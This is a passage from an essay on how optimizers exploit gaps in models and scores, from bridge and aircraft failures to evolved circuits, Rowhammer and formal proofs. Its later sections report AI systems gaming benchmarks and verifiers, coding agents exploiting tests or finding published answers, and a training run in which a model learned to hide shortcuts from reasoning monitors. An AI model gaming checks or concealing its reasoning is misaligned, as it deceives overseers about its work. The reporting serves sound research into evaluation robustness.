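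This effect, too, was already on record. Belykh and colleagues count about 30 bridges that have swayed under pedestrians, with a technical report as early as 1972. Newland's *Vibration of the London Millennium Bridge* (2003) mentions a 1993 paper that few engineers knew, about a bridge of similar size. In Paris in 1999, 150 people danced to a beat on the new Passerelle Solferino to check for vibration. The test covered only the kinds of movement that somebody had thought of, and the bridge still swayed on its opening day.

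The Millennium Bridge reopened in February 2002 with 37 viscous dampers, which work like shock absorbers, and a set of tuned weights. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith wanted standard design procedures to include a check for the effect. *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, by their Arup colleagues Low and Burnton, explains how to carry out that check.

### The Comet: a test specimen that outlived the aircraft

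The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. At cruising height, the cabin pressure was 8.25 pounds per square inch (57 kPa) higher than the pressure outside, so every flight stretched the fuselage once. De Havilland designed the cabin to withstand two and a half times that difference and tested it to twice that difference. The company and the British airworthiness authority both believed that a cabin able to survive twice its normal pressure difference would not fail by fatigue in service.

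De Havilland tested the Comet's fuselage for fatigue, and the safety margin looked wide. A front section withstood about 18,000 pressurizations before it cracked at the corner of a window. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up in flight after about 1,290 and 900 pressurized flights, killing 56 people. Investigators at Farnborough then put another Comet in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into its cabin. The cabin failed after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, about a sixth of what the test section had withstood.

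Before the fatigue test, engineers had loaded the test section about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure. This protected the section in a way that aircraft in service were not protected, even though it seemed to make the test more severe. The loads permanently stretched the metal at the window corners. When the engineers released the pressure, the surrounding metal, which had stretched only elastically, sprang back and compressed the corners. Each later pressurization first had to overcome that compression, so the corners were under less tension and cracks grew more slowly.

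The investigators also found that the stress at the window corners was about 70 percent of the metal's ultimate strength, much higher than the company had calculated. Aircraft makers have since kept the airframe for fatigue tests separate from the one for strength tests. The Comet is a warning to optimizers about data, because the measured fatigue life of 18,000 cycles was accurate but came from a test structure with a different history from the aircraft that would fly.

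### Sleipner A: a coarse model at one joint

Sleipner A was a concrete base with 24 hollow cells, designed to support a Norwegian gas platform in 82 m of water. On August 23, 1991, its builders were partly submerging it in a fjord near Stavanger, a normal step before fitting the deck, when a wall gave way at a depth of about 65 m. The crew escaped, but the base sank and broke up on the seabed, causing losses of around $700 million. The builders had completed eleven similar bases, several for deeper water, and had used a well-established finite-element program.

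Where three round cells meet, they leave a triangular shaft. In Sleipner A, some of these shafts were open to the sea, so the water pressed outward on their walls. The designers' model divided the region into too few, poorly shaped elements, and it underestimated the shear force in the walls by 47 percent. The real force was therefore about 1.9 times what they had designed for. The steel reinforcement at the joint was also too poorly anchored to make up the difference. A finer analysis after the accident predicted failure at 62 m, very close to the actual depth.

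This was an error in solving the equations and involved no new physics. Babuška and Oden believe engineers can check for this kind of error with high confidence, and the company's engineers did so for the replacement, using hand calculations as an independent check. The long record of successful platforms was good evidence about the type of structure, but it provided no evidence about this particular mesh.

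### Ariane 5: software outside its validity range

The European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. Its guidance units used software that had worked well on the smaller Ariane 4. One routine, which aligned the units before launch, kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff. This had allowed the Ariane 4 team to restart an interrupted countdown quickly, but it served no purpose on Ariane 5.

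The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a signed 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded the limit and the unit shut down. The backup, running identical software, had shut down the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

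The programmers had identified seven variables that might cause an overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep the processor below 80 percent of its capacity, and partly because the values seemed to be well within range, as they were on Ariane 4. The duplicate unit protected against a broken part but not against this assumption, which both units shared. The inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the guidance unit's specification contained no data on Ariane 5's trajectory and that nobody had run the unit through a simulated flight along it. The board recommended such tests with real equipment, a review of the range of every variable, and a rule that sensors should keep sending their best estimates even after an error.

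### Refinement and plain error

Only at Tacoma Narrows is it clear that the pursuit of a better score carried the design into the gap.

| Case | What the designers were economizing on | How much that contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows | Steel and about $4 million | Decisively: the saving came from the stiffness that had kept earlier decks steady |
| Millennium Bridge | Height and visual bulk | Partly: a light deck needs fewer walkers to set it swaying, but heavy road bridges have swayed too |
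| Comet | Weight | Partly: a thin skin raised the stress, but the misleading test was a separate mistake |
| Ariane 5 | Processor time and new software | Partly: both savings were safe on Ariane 4 |
| Sleipner A | Nothing unusual | Little: the model was wrong for the design they already had |

The difference affects what kind of check will help. A second engineer using a different program would probably have caught the error in Sleipner A. The three reviewers of the Tacoma design in 1938 had no such chance, because they reasoned from the same theory as Moisseiff. After the box-girder collapses, a British committee recommended an independent check of every bridge design, and Firth's *Learning from history* argues for wider use of such checks. They work best when the checker does not start from the designer's assumptions.

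Optimizers also make ordinary errors more dangerous. At Sleipner, an optimizer would have removed concrete from the weak joint because, in the model, that joint appeared stronger than necessary.

### Failures are remembered and successes are not

All five cases start from something that went wrong, as does Sibly and Walker's work. To estimate the risk of extending an accepted method, one also needs the number of designs that did so and held, and nobody seems to have counted them. Suppose nine in ten collapsed bridges came at the end of a run of ever more slender designs. If the same were true of nine in ten bridges still standing, an engineer couldn't use that pattern to predict whether the next bridge would collapse. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge, which was shallow by the standards of its time, also moved in the wind, but engineers stiffened it and it still carries traffic.

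The available counts of failures are poor. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* discusses an American database in which New York had many failures, probably because the state reported them more diligently, and 1993 had nearly twice as many as any other year because of floods. *Learning from 15 Failures* proposed a databank that would include near misses, so that engineers could work out how often each type of accident occurs. The limited evidence suggests that unfamiliar effects are a minor cause. In Washington State, floods have destroyed more bridges than anything else. Blockley (1977), in *Analysis of Structural Failures*, rated 23 major accidents and found that human error of one form or another dominated. Petroski himself, in Utne Reader's *"Good Enough" Bridges Aren't Good Enough*, notes that major bridge failures are uncommon.

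We can't use these cases to estimate how often refined designs fail. They are much better evidence about the mechanisms of failure, because investigators could often reproduce what had happened. Arup's engineers made the Millennium Bridge sway by adding people and stopped it by adding dampers. The Farnborough team broke a Comet in a water tank. These experiments would be just as convincing however rare such failures were.

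### What safety factors cover

Most structures stand despite neglected effects, mainly because of the *safety factor*, the ratio of the strength a designer must provide to the load the designer calculates. With a factor of 1.5, a structure can carry 50 percent more than the calculated load, whatever the source of the extra load. The factor protects unusually well against unknown effects because designers don't have to identify them.

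In practice both loads and strengths vary, so the protection is probabilistic. Suppose the average strength is 1.5 times the average load, and each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percent of its average. The load then exceeds the strength, and the structure fails, with a probability of about 0.3 percent. If an effect that nobody modeled raises every load by a fifth, the probability of failure rises about twentyfold, to 6 percent. That is a serious risk, but if ten such structures are built independently, there is still a chance of 0.94¹⁰, or about 54 percent, that all ten survive even though the designers overlooked something important.

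A safety factor applies to a particular quantity, so it protects against a neglected effect only if the effect acts through that quantity. At Sleipner A the neglected effect did act through the shear, but the shear was 1.9 times the calculated value and used up the whole margin. The Comet's cabin had a large safety factor against bursting, which its makers wrongly believed would also protect it from fatigue. Extra strength would have helped the Tacoma bridge little once the wind was feeding in more energy than the structure could absorb. Computer arithmetic can fail abruptly, since the largest value a signed 16-bit integer can hold is 32,767.

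Design codes cover some of these gaps by requiring specific checks, such as the wind-tunnel test, usually because an earlier failure showed they were needed. Codes, too, are valid only within a certain range, as the Tokyo handlebar showed. Their safety factors also rest partly on experience with structures that were stronger than calculated, because builders rounded plates up to the next standard thickness, and walls and floors stiffened frames that the designer had treated as bare. An optimized part usually lacks these extras, so it can satisfy the same code as its predecessors with less spare strength.

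## Circuits, software and proofs: how closed are digital domains?

If any optimization problems are closed, they should be digital ones, because digital systems follow rules that people wrote, whereas engineers can only partly measure the surroundings in which bridges and aircraft work. A logic gate turns inputs into 0 or 1 according to a table, a processor's manual defines the result of every instruction, and a proof either follows from its axioms or doesn't. But a computer is a physical object that follows its rules only under conditions its designers arranged, and a proof about a program covers only what the theorem states.

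### An evolved circuit that used its chip's physics

In work first presented in 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had an evolutionary program design a circuit directly on a chip, without a simulator. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

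The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a grid of logic cells that software can rewire. It had 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson let the program use a 10 × 10 corner. The corner had no clock and no outside components for measuring time. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat about 100,000 times more slowly, and many people thought the task impossible.

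A string of 1,800 bits set every connection and function in the corner. The program started with 50 random strings, loaded each into the chip, and played it five half-second bursts of each tone. The score was proportional to

|k₁ Σ v(1 kHz) − k₂ Σ v(10 kHz)|,

where v is the output voltage added up over one burst and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The program kept the best string and bred the other 49 from the high scorers, with random changes. After about 4,100 generations the circuit made no visible errors. The whole run took two to three weeks.

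Even this simple score could reward useless circuits. With both constants set to 1, slight quirks in the measuring equipment gave points to circuits that merely connected the input to the output, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson had to adjust the constants until such circuits scored zero.

Thompson tested which cells the finished circuit relied on by fixing the outputs of as many as possible at constant values without harming its behavior, which left 32 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, so an engineer simplifying the circuit diagram would have deleted them. Yet fixing them made the circuit worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggested that they acted through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

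The circuit worked across the 10°C range in which it had evolved. When a light bulb beside the chip or open laboratory windows on a cool evening took the temperature outside that range, the output flickered for one of the two tones. Thompson also moved the final population to another region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7 percent of its performance there, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of perfect. Another 100 generations restored perfect behavior.

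Thompson expected trouble on other chips but did not try one in that paper. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, tested a different evolved circuit, a pulse generator, on three more chips of the same make and model. Two produced no output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency. The circuit had been unsteady even on its own chip, so a more stable one might transfer better. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports evolving a tone discriminator on current hardware, so evolving one doesn't depend on a particular device from the 1990s.

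Nominally identical chips differ. Whitley and colleagues built a simple oscillator by hand and found that its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz across four chips, a spread of about 6 percent. Ordinary digital circuits tolerate this variation because designers deliberately accept restrictions. A logic gate is a group of transistors that amplifies strongly, so its voltage normally settles at one extreme or the other. A clock makes every part of the circuit wait until the voltages have settled, and the manufacturer guarantees the result over a stated range of temperatures and supply voltages.

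Thompson deliberately dropped these restrictions, so there was no longer a reason to treat the chip as digital. Circuit design is therefore a closed problem for an optimizer only while its designs obey the rules other designers follow. The alternative is to test candidates over the full range of conditions they will meet. Thompson later continued the evolution on five chips held at extremes of temperature and power supply, and got reasonably robust circuits in four cases out of five.

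### A radio receiver that nobody asked for

Thompson measured the score on real hardware, so the optimizer had no flawed simulator to exploit, but it could exploit the laboratory around the hardware. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which Layzell evolved circuits from ten transistors. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal, that ran at 25 kHz without the capacitor that normally sets the timing.

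Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. Ten of 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency unstable. They were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Each test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board, connected to an open switch, acted as the aerial.

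A simulator would have produced this result only if somebody had thought to simulate the neighboring computers. Bird and Layzell point out that an experimenter who builds a simulation decides in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect the design. Testing on real hardware removes that limit, which helps an optimizer find new solutions but makes it harder to know what a design depends on. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Earlier circuits had used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and failed when it was disconnected. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed one typical oscillator's frequency by as much as 30 percent.

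The radio combines two of the failures from the start of this account. The problem statement left out the influence of radio waves, and the score rewarded amplitude and a briefly steady frequency, which a receiver can supply as well as an oscillator can. A longer test would have exposed the receivers but not the soldering iron's role, because that circuit really was oscillating.

### Memory errors and timing leaks

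Most optimizers produce programs rather than rewiring chips. Programs reach the hardware only through its *instruction set*, which defines the operations a processor can perform and their results. By this definition, reading one place in memory leaves the rest unchanged, but that is only approximately true of the physical hardware.

Main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the computer renews every row of cells, typically every 64 milliseconds. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. If a program opens the same row often enough between two renewals, a bit in a neighboring row can flip, although no instruction wrote to it. Researchers described this effect, known as Rowhammer, in 2014. *JENGA* (2026) notes that smaller cells make it worse.

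Yağlıkçı, Tuğrul and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial Variation-Aware Read Disturbance Defenses*, collect figures showing how far the margin has shrunk. In published tests, chips made in 2012 and 2013 first lost a bit after 69,000 or 139,000 activations. Some made between 2018 and 2020 did so after 4,800 activations of each neighboring row, with their built-in protection switched off. The threshold varies about tenfold between rows in one chip. In most of the modules they tested, a row's position did not reliably predict how weak it was, so a manufacturer that measures a sample of rows can easily miss the weakest.

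Memory makers said the defenses they added had solved the problem, but researchers found ways around them. The defenses could track only a small number of rows at once, according to Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues (2021) in *Stop! Hammer Time*. The makers publish little about how the defenses work, so customers can't state the conditions under which the memory is safe. Defenses can also create new weaknesses. The attacks in *JENGA* exploit activation-counting defenses in systems that must respond within a guaranteed time.

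Most descriptions of what a program does leave out how long it takes. TU Graz's *System Security 2* (2022), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a function that checks a four-digit PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong one. The function accepts the right PIN and rejects every other, so no test of its answers will find a fault. But it takes slightly longer when more of the leading digits are right, so its running time reveals part of the PIN. Power consumption and the contents of the processor's cache, its fast memory, can leak information in similar ways.

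Processors leak information even when programmers avoid such shortcuts. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, leaving the program's official state exactly as the instruction set specifies. But the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, which other programs can detect by timing their own memory accesses. Spectre and Meltdown, the flaws made public in 2018, came from this optimization. Chip designers had increased speed while preserving every result the instruction set defined, but the instruction set did not define secrecy as one of those results.

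### Whether these effects matter in practice

Some engineers who work on hardware and software security think outsiders greatly exaggerate the importance of physical side effects. One argued that eight years after Rowhammer was discovered, dozens of researchers had reproduced it but nobody had found an attack in the wild that used it. The attacks are slow and unreliable, and they require the target to run the attacker's code. On this view, a system can be secure despite physical side effects as long as it refuses to run untrusted programs.

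Field data partly support the skeptics. In earlier laboratory studies, between 18 and 100 percent of the memory tested was vulnerable. For *FLIPPYRAM*, Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) handed out thousands of USB drives with an automatic test and received 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers. Bits flipped in 126 of the sets, or 12.5 percent. This probably underestimates how much memory is susceptible, because in more than half of the sets the software failed to work out the memory layout, which most of the tests required. Heckel and colleagues think better tools might raise the figure to between 20 and 40 percent. The volunteers picked up their drives at conferences, so their computers may also not be typical.

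The lack of known attacks is good evidence that human attackers have easier options. It is weaker evidence about an AI agent that writes and runs its own code, because the agent already has the access that skeptics say an attacker lacks. Still, the evolved circuits exploited physics because each candidate ran on bare hardware, where small physical effects changed its score. A program that writes a sorting routine and is scored on correct output is not rewarded for small physical effects in this way. Developers who use an optimizer for ordinary software have more reason to worry about gaps in the software itself than about the physics of the hardware.

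*Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an online catalogue, lists many systems that can run any program, although nobody designed them as programming languages. They include PowerPoint animations, the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, and a single processor instruction that only copies data. In another case from the catalogue, attackers built a virtual computer out of the operations in an image-compression format and, with the help of a memory bug, used it to break into dissidents' devices. A developer who lets an optimizer supply "only an image" may therefore be allowing far more actions than the phrase suggests.

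### What a proof about a program covers

Testing can reach only a tiny fraction of the states a large program can be in. *Formal verification* aims to cover all of them by proving mathematically that the program meets its specification, with a computer checking the proof. Such a proof is a much stronger guarantee than passing a test suite, which AI agents have often learned to game. Compilers and operating-system kernels have been verified this way.

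Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three verified systems that keep data consistent across several machines. Some caused servers to crash or return wrong results. The proofs covered the distributed protocols, which are hard to get right, and none of the bugs were found there.

| Where the bug lay | Number | What that part does |
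|---|---|---|
| Interface code | 11 | Connects the verified program to the disk, the network and its users |
| Specification | 3 | States what the program should do |
| Verification tools | 2 | Check the proof and build the program |

The proofs held, and the failures clustered at the boundary of what had been proved. One specification, for example, allowed the same request to be carried out twice. This clustering helps a team know where to look for the remaining risk. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a testing tool aimed at the unproved parts, and it could detect 13 of the 16 failures automatically.

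In the other well-known case from 2017, the flaw did not contradict any proof. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, the phone and the network exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2017) showed that if the third message arrived twice, many devices would install the same key again and restart the counter that numbers their packets.

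The counter matters because the encryption combines each packet P with a stream of bits K(n) that depends on the key and the packet's number n:

C = P ⊕ K(n),

where ⊕ adds bits without carrying. If two packets share the same number, the streams cancel:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

Anyone who knows or guesses one packet can then read the other. The theorem remains true because the key stays secret and both identities are genuine, but the proof had no step in which a device installs a key. Some Android and Linux devices fared worse because they erased the key from memory after first using it, as the standard seemed to recommend. When the message came again, they installed an all-zero key.

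An optimizer would make this kind of gap more harmful. Suppose a developer asks for the fastest program that provably satisfies a specification. The optimizer could remove anything the specification omits to make the program faster, including constant running time, protection against repeated requests, or the erasure of old passwords. Compilers already do this on a small scale. If a programmer adds a line that overwrites a password once it is no longer needed, the compiler may correctly delete that line because the program never reads the overwritten memory.

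A fuller specification would help, but software rests on layers that often lack one. In *Escaping the Quicksand*, a July 2026 draft, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod note that no specification language for C programs is remotely as well established as C itself. They describe two parts of GCC, a widely used compiler, that make incompatible assumptions about what a pointer to memory is. A proof that runs from source code down to the processor needs a precise account of every layer in between, and each account written so far has taken a sizable team many years. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod recommend starting with specifications that a computer can use to judge test results, since writing one forces people to decide what should happen in every case. That would catch many omissions, but presumably not an effect nobody had thought of, such as radio interference.

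### Machine-checked mathematics

Pure mathematics does not depend on disks, networks or weather. In a proof checker such as Lean, a person writes the theorem in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks whether every step of the proof follows from the axioms. An optimizer that searches for proofs is scored on whether the kernel accepts them.

If the kernel is sound, every candidate's score equals its worth, so the gap ε is zero and the optimizer's curse disappears. Suppose a human or AI reviewer wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million. An optimizer that submits a billion bad proofs will get about a thousand accepted. A sound kernel will accept none, however long the search runs.

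The results of late 2026 show how well this works. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, with a version for Lean. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of k values and each constraint links two variables, so that any value of one allows exactly one value of the other. It states that for every small ε there is some k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints can be satisfied together from puzzles where at most a fraction ε can. NP-hard problems are almost certainly impractical to solve in general. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximation methods is NP-hard.

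Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In engineering, a design unlike anything tested before deserves the most suspicion, because nobody knows how accurate the model is for such designs. When a result can be checked exactly, its novelty is no reason for extra suspicion.

A result can contradict experts' expectations even when the problem is closed. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations. Decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, which outside researchers have since re-proved. In November it published an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes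 both results. The exponent also has a formal proof in Lean. Doubling n multiplies the work by 8 under the schoolbook method and by about 4.8 with the new exponent.

That theorem also shows how a closed problem can be part of an open one. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices, and it ignores constant factors and the time spent moving data. An engineer who wants a faster program for matrices of ordinary size has a different problem, which the proof does not solve.

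A kernel cannot determine whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. In the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, k may depend on ε. If someone accidentally wrote that a single k works for every ε, the meaning would change. Random values satisfy each constraint with probability 1/k, so some choice of values always satisfies at least that fraction of the constraints. For any ε below 1/k, puzzles of the second kind would not exist, and telling the two kinds apart would be trivial. Lean accepts both versions as well-formed, and only a reader who knows the subject can pick the right one.

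Smaller mistakes are easier to make. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. An optimizer asked whether two different natural numbers can have a difference of zero can therefore correctly prove that they can. Something similar happened with a real problem in November 2025, when Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of the 124th entry in Thomas Bloom's online list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The question is whether all large enough numbers are sums of powers of certain bases. The formal version counted 1 as a power, and Aristotle's proof of it was correct. The proof left open a much harder version, from a 1996 paper, that excludes 1. Checking a statement and its definitions still takes far less reading than checking a long proof.

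Errors can also come from outside the checker. Lean lets users mark a gap in a proof with a placeholder or add their own axioms, and a single false axiom makes everything provable. A careful reader therefore has Lean list the axioms that a finished theorem depends on. The programs around a proof can also fail, as did the two faulty tools that Fonseca and colleagues found. A flipped bit in memory could in principle turn a rejection into an acceptance, but repeating the check on another computer makes that extremely unlikely.

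Repeating a check won't catch a bug in the kernel, because every copy will make the same mistake, as both guidance units did on Ariane 5. Kernels are small enough for people to inspect closely, and a second kernel written by a different team adds real protection. That second kernel becomes more useful as the search gets more powerful. A mathematician might work for a lifetime without hitting a rare bug that lets a false proof through, but an optimizer trying a billion candidates has far more chances to hit it, and would be rewarded when the kernel accepted the false proof.

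## What AI optimizers have done in tasks thought to be closed

Most checkers are less carefully built than the kernel of a proof assistant, and AI optimizers have exploited faults in many of them. This behavior predates today's AI agents. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects examples from decades of evolutionary computing. In one, a program evolved to repair software got a perfect score by deleting the file of correct answers that the test compared with its output. Recent systems write code for real use, run laboratories and work for hours with network access. Examples from these systems include failures of all three assumptions behind a closed problem, which concern the score, the model and the permitted actions.

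### Faster code for graphics processors

AI models do most of their arithmetic in small programs that run on graphics processors. Programmers call these kernels too, though they have nothing to do with proof checkers. Writing a fast one looks like a closed problem, because a reference program supplies the right answer and a clock supplies the time. KernelBench, a popular set of such tasks, scores a new kernel by

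speedup = running time of the reference / running time of the new kernel,

provided that the two outputs match.

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which has language models write kernels and then combines the best ones. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's figure of speedups between 10 and 100 times, and reports that an outsider examined the kernels and found some of them to be bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the company's later statement that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

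*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a fault of this kind in KernelBench. The test ran the reference program first, and the new kernel then received the same memory for its output, with the correct answers still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the output would pass. If running time is proportional to the work done, a kernel that does a hundredth of the work seems 100 times faster. The fix was to run the new kernel before the reference.

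Optimizers can also exploit the way a task measures time. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that a model in training began to create extra streams, which are separate queues of work for the processor. This distorted the timing, so the benchmark showed an 18-fold speedup although the computation was no faster. The paper warns that detecting such exploits often takes careful human inspection.

Sakana AI later built a stricter test, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). By November 2026 most developers of such systems had some defenses, and *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists these defenses. Kevin's developers give no reward to code that falls back on PyTorch, the library the reference is written in. CUDA-L1's developers check for results that the program has put off calculating. Another team uses an exploit detector that it keeps revising,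 along with strict audits by people and AI.

*CUDA Agent* (2026) replaces the raw speedup as the training reward with one of four grades, −1, 1, 2 or 3, based on correctness and speed. A false speedup of 100 then gets no more reward than a genuinely fast kernel with the top grade. This cap removes the extreme scores that make heavy-tailed errors so damaging. But a false speedup that passes the correctness check still gets the top grade, so the checks remain necessary.

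### Loose verifiers in mathematical search

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite programs that search for mathematical objects. A second program, the verifier, scores the objects those programs find. In an example from *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), AlphaEvolve proposes the centers of some circles, and the verifier scores them by computing the largest radius they allow. The verifier is much less rigorous than a proof kernel unless someone designs it to be rigorous.

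*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) reports applying AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and matching or improving on the best known results for many of them. Terence Tao, who worked on the project, wrote on his blog that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding exploits in the verifiers. One problem was to find a polygon in which every vertex is equidistant from four other vertices. The verifier treated distances as equal if they matched to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by placing many of the points in almost the same spot.

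It is easy to see why this works. Suppose the verifier treats two distances as equal if they differ by less than δ. Take eight points on a circle, in two clusters of four on opposite sides, with each cluster less than δ across. For any point P in one cluster and any two points Q and R in the other, the triangle inequality gives

|PQ − PR| ≤ QR < δ,

so all eight points pass. Tightening the tolerance to a billionth or a trillionth makes no difference, because the optimizer can always move the points closer together, at least until the computer's arithmetic can no longer tell them apart. Tao's remedy was to use exact arithmetic, or arithmetic that keeps guaranteed upper and lower limits on every number, and to score each candidate by the worst case.

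The team needed at most a few hours to set up a problem. This speed is a great strength of the method, but it means that each problem has a new verifier, whereas thousands of people have used the same proof kernel and had a chance to find its faults. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* therefore leaves mathematicians to design scores that reflect the mathematics they intend and to prove whatever general statement the examples suggest.

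### How often coding agents exploit their tests

Coding agents write and run programs to complete a task, and automatic tests usually determine whether they succeeded. Measured rates of score exploitation, which researchers usually call reward hacking, vary widely with the task. The evaluation group METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (30 percent) on research-engineering tasks, but in 0.7 percent of runs on a broader set of software tasks. The model could read the scoring code in the research tasks, which probably explains much of the difference.

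In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, agents also exploited the scoring much more often on nine problems that turned out to be ambiguous than on the rest. Some of the nine had several right answers, but the tests accepted only an arbitrary one. In others, the tests contradicted the instructions, for example by requiring a 0 where the statement asked for positive integers. An honest program is unlikely to pass such tests, and the paper describes what an agent should do in these cases as debatable.

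Many commonly used tasks have faults that agents can exploit. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) audited 1,968 tasks and found that leading models could exploit 323 of them, or 16 percent. This figure counts the tasks that models could exploit, but an agent may not exploit a fault even when it can.

In 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, studied how often agents found a published answer instead of solving the problem. An AI auditor read 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which had passed, and identified several ways the agent found such answers. Under stricter conditions, the benchmark score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. More than a quarter of its apparent successes disappeared, though the stricter conditions may also have removed some legitimate help.

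It isn't clear that newer models exploit scores less. Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of zero in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, but Cursor caught a later model in the same family looking up answers. Evidently, a clean result on one set of tasks is weak evidence of a clean result on another. In July 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking ability. These studies can't establish a trend because they use different tasks and definitions.

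### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Developers can catch some of this behavior by reading a model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which Google accidentally penalized the model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning as well as for taking them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

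If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and the number had grown by the same 26 percent, its written reasoning would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and left out 11. At the end, it would have mentioned 80 of 126 and left out 46. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have counted about 10 percent fewer shortcuts, although the model was taking 26 percent more.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported a similar effect in 2025.

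However, leaving a model's reasoning alone during training may not be enough to keep it honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from their original behavior. They learned to exploit the score while writing as though they were solving the problem honestly, even though the training did not penalize them for admitting the exploit.

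### The A-Lab's disputed materials

A well-known recent dispute over an incomplete model of the world concerns the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mix powders and heat them in furnaces. Software identifies the product from its X-ray diffraction pattern (the angles at which a crystal scatters X-rays) and chooses what to try next without waiting for a person.

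Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* in November 2023 that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from databases of compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Those calculations give every element in a crystal its own fixed positions. In a real crystal, two similar metals often share positions at random, which chemists call disorder.

Disorder also makes the product hard to identify. An ordered crystal and its disordered version can have diffraction patterns that differ only in a few weak peaks. So software that fits the measured pattern to the predicted ordered structure can get a reasonable match even when the product is a known disordered material.

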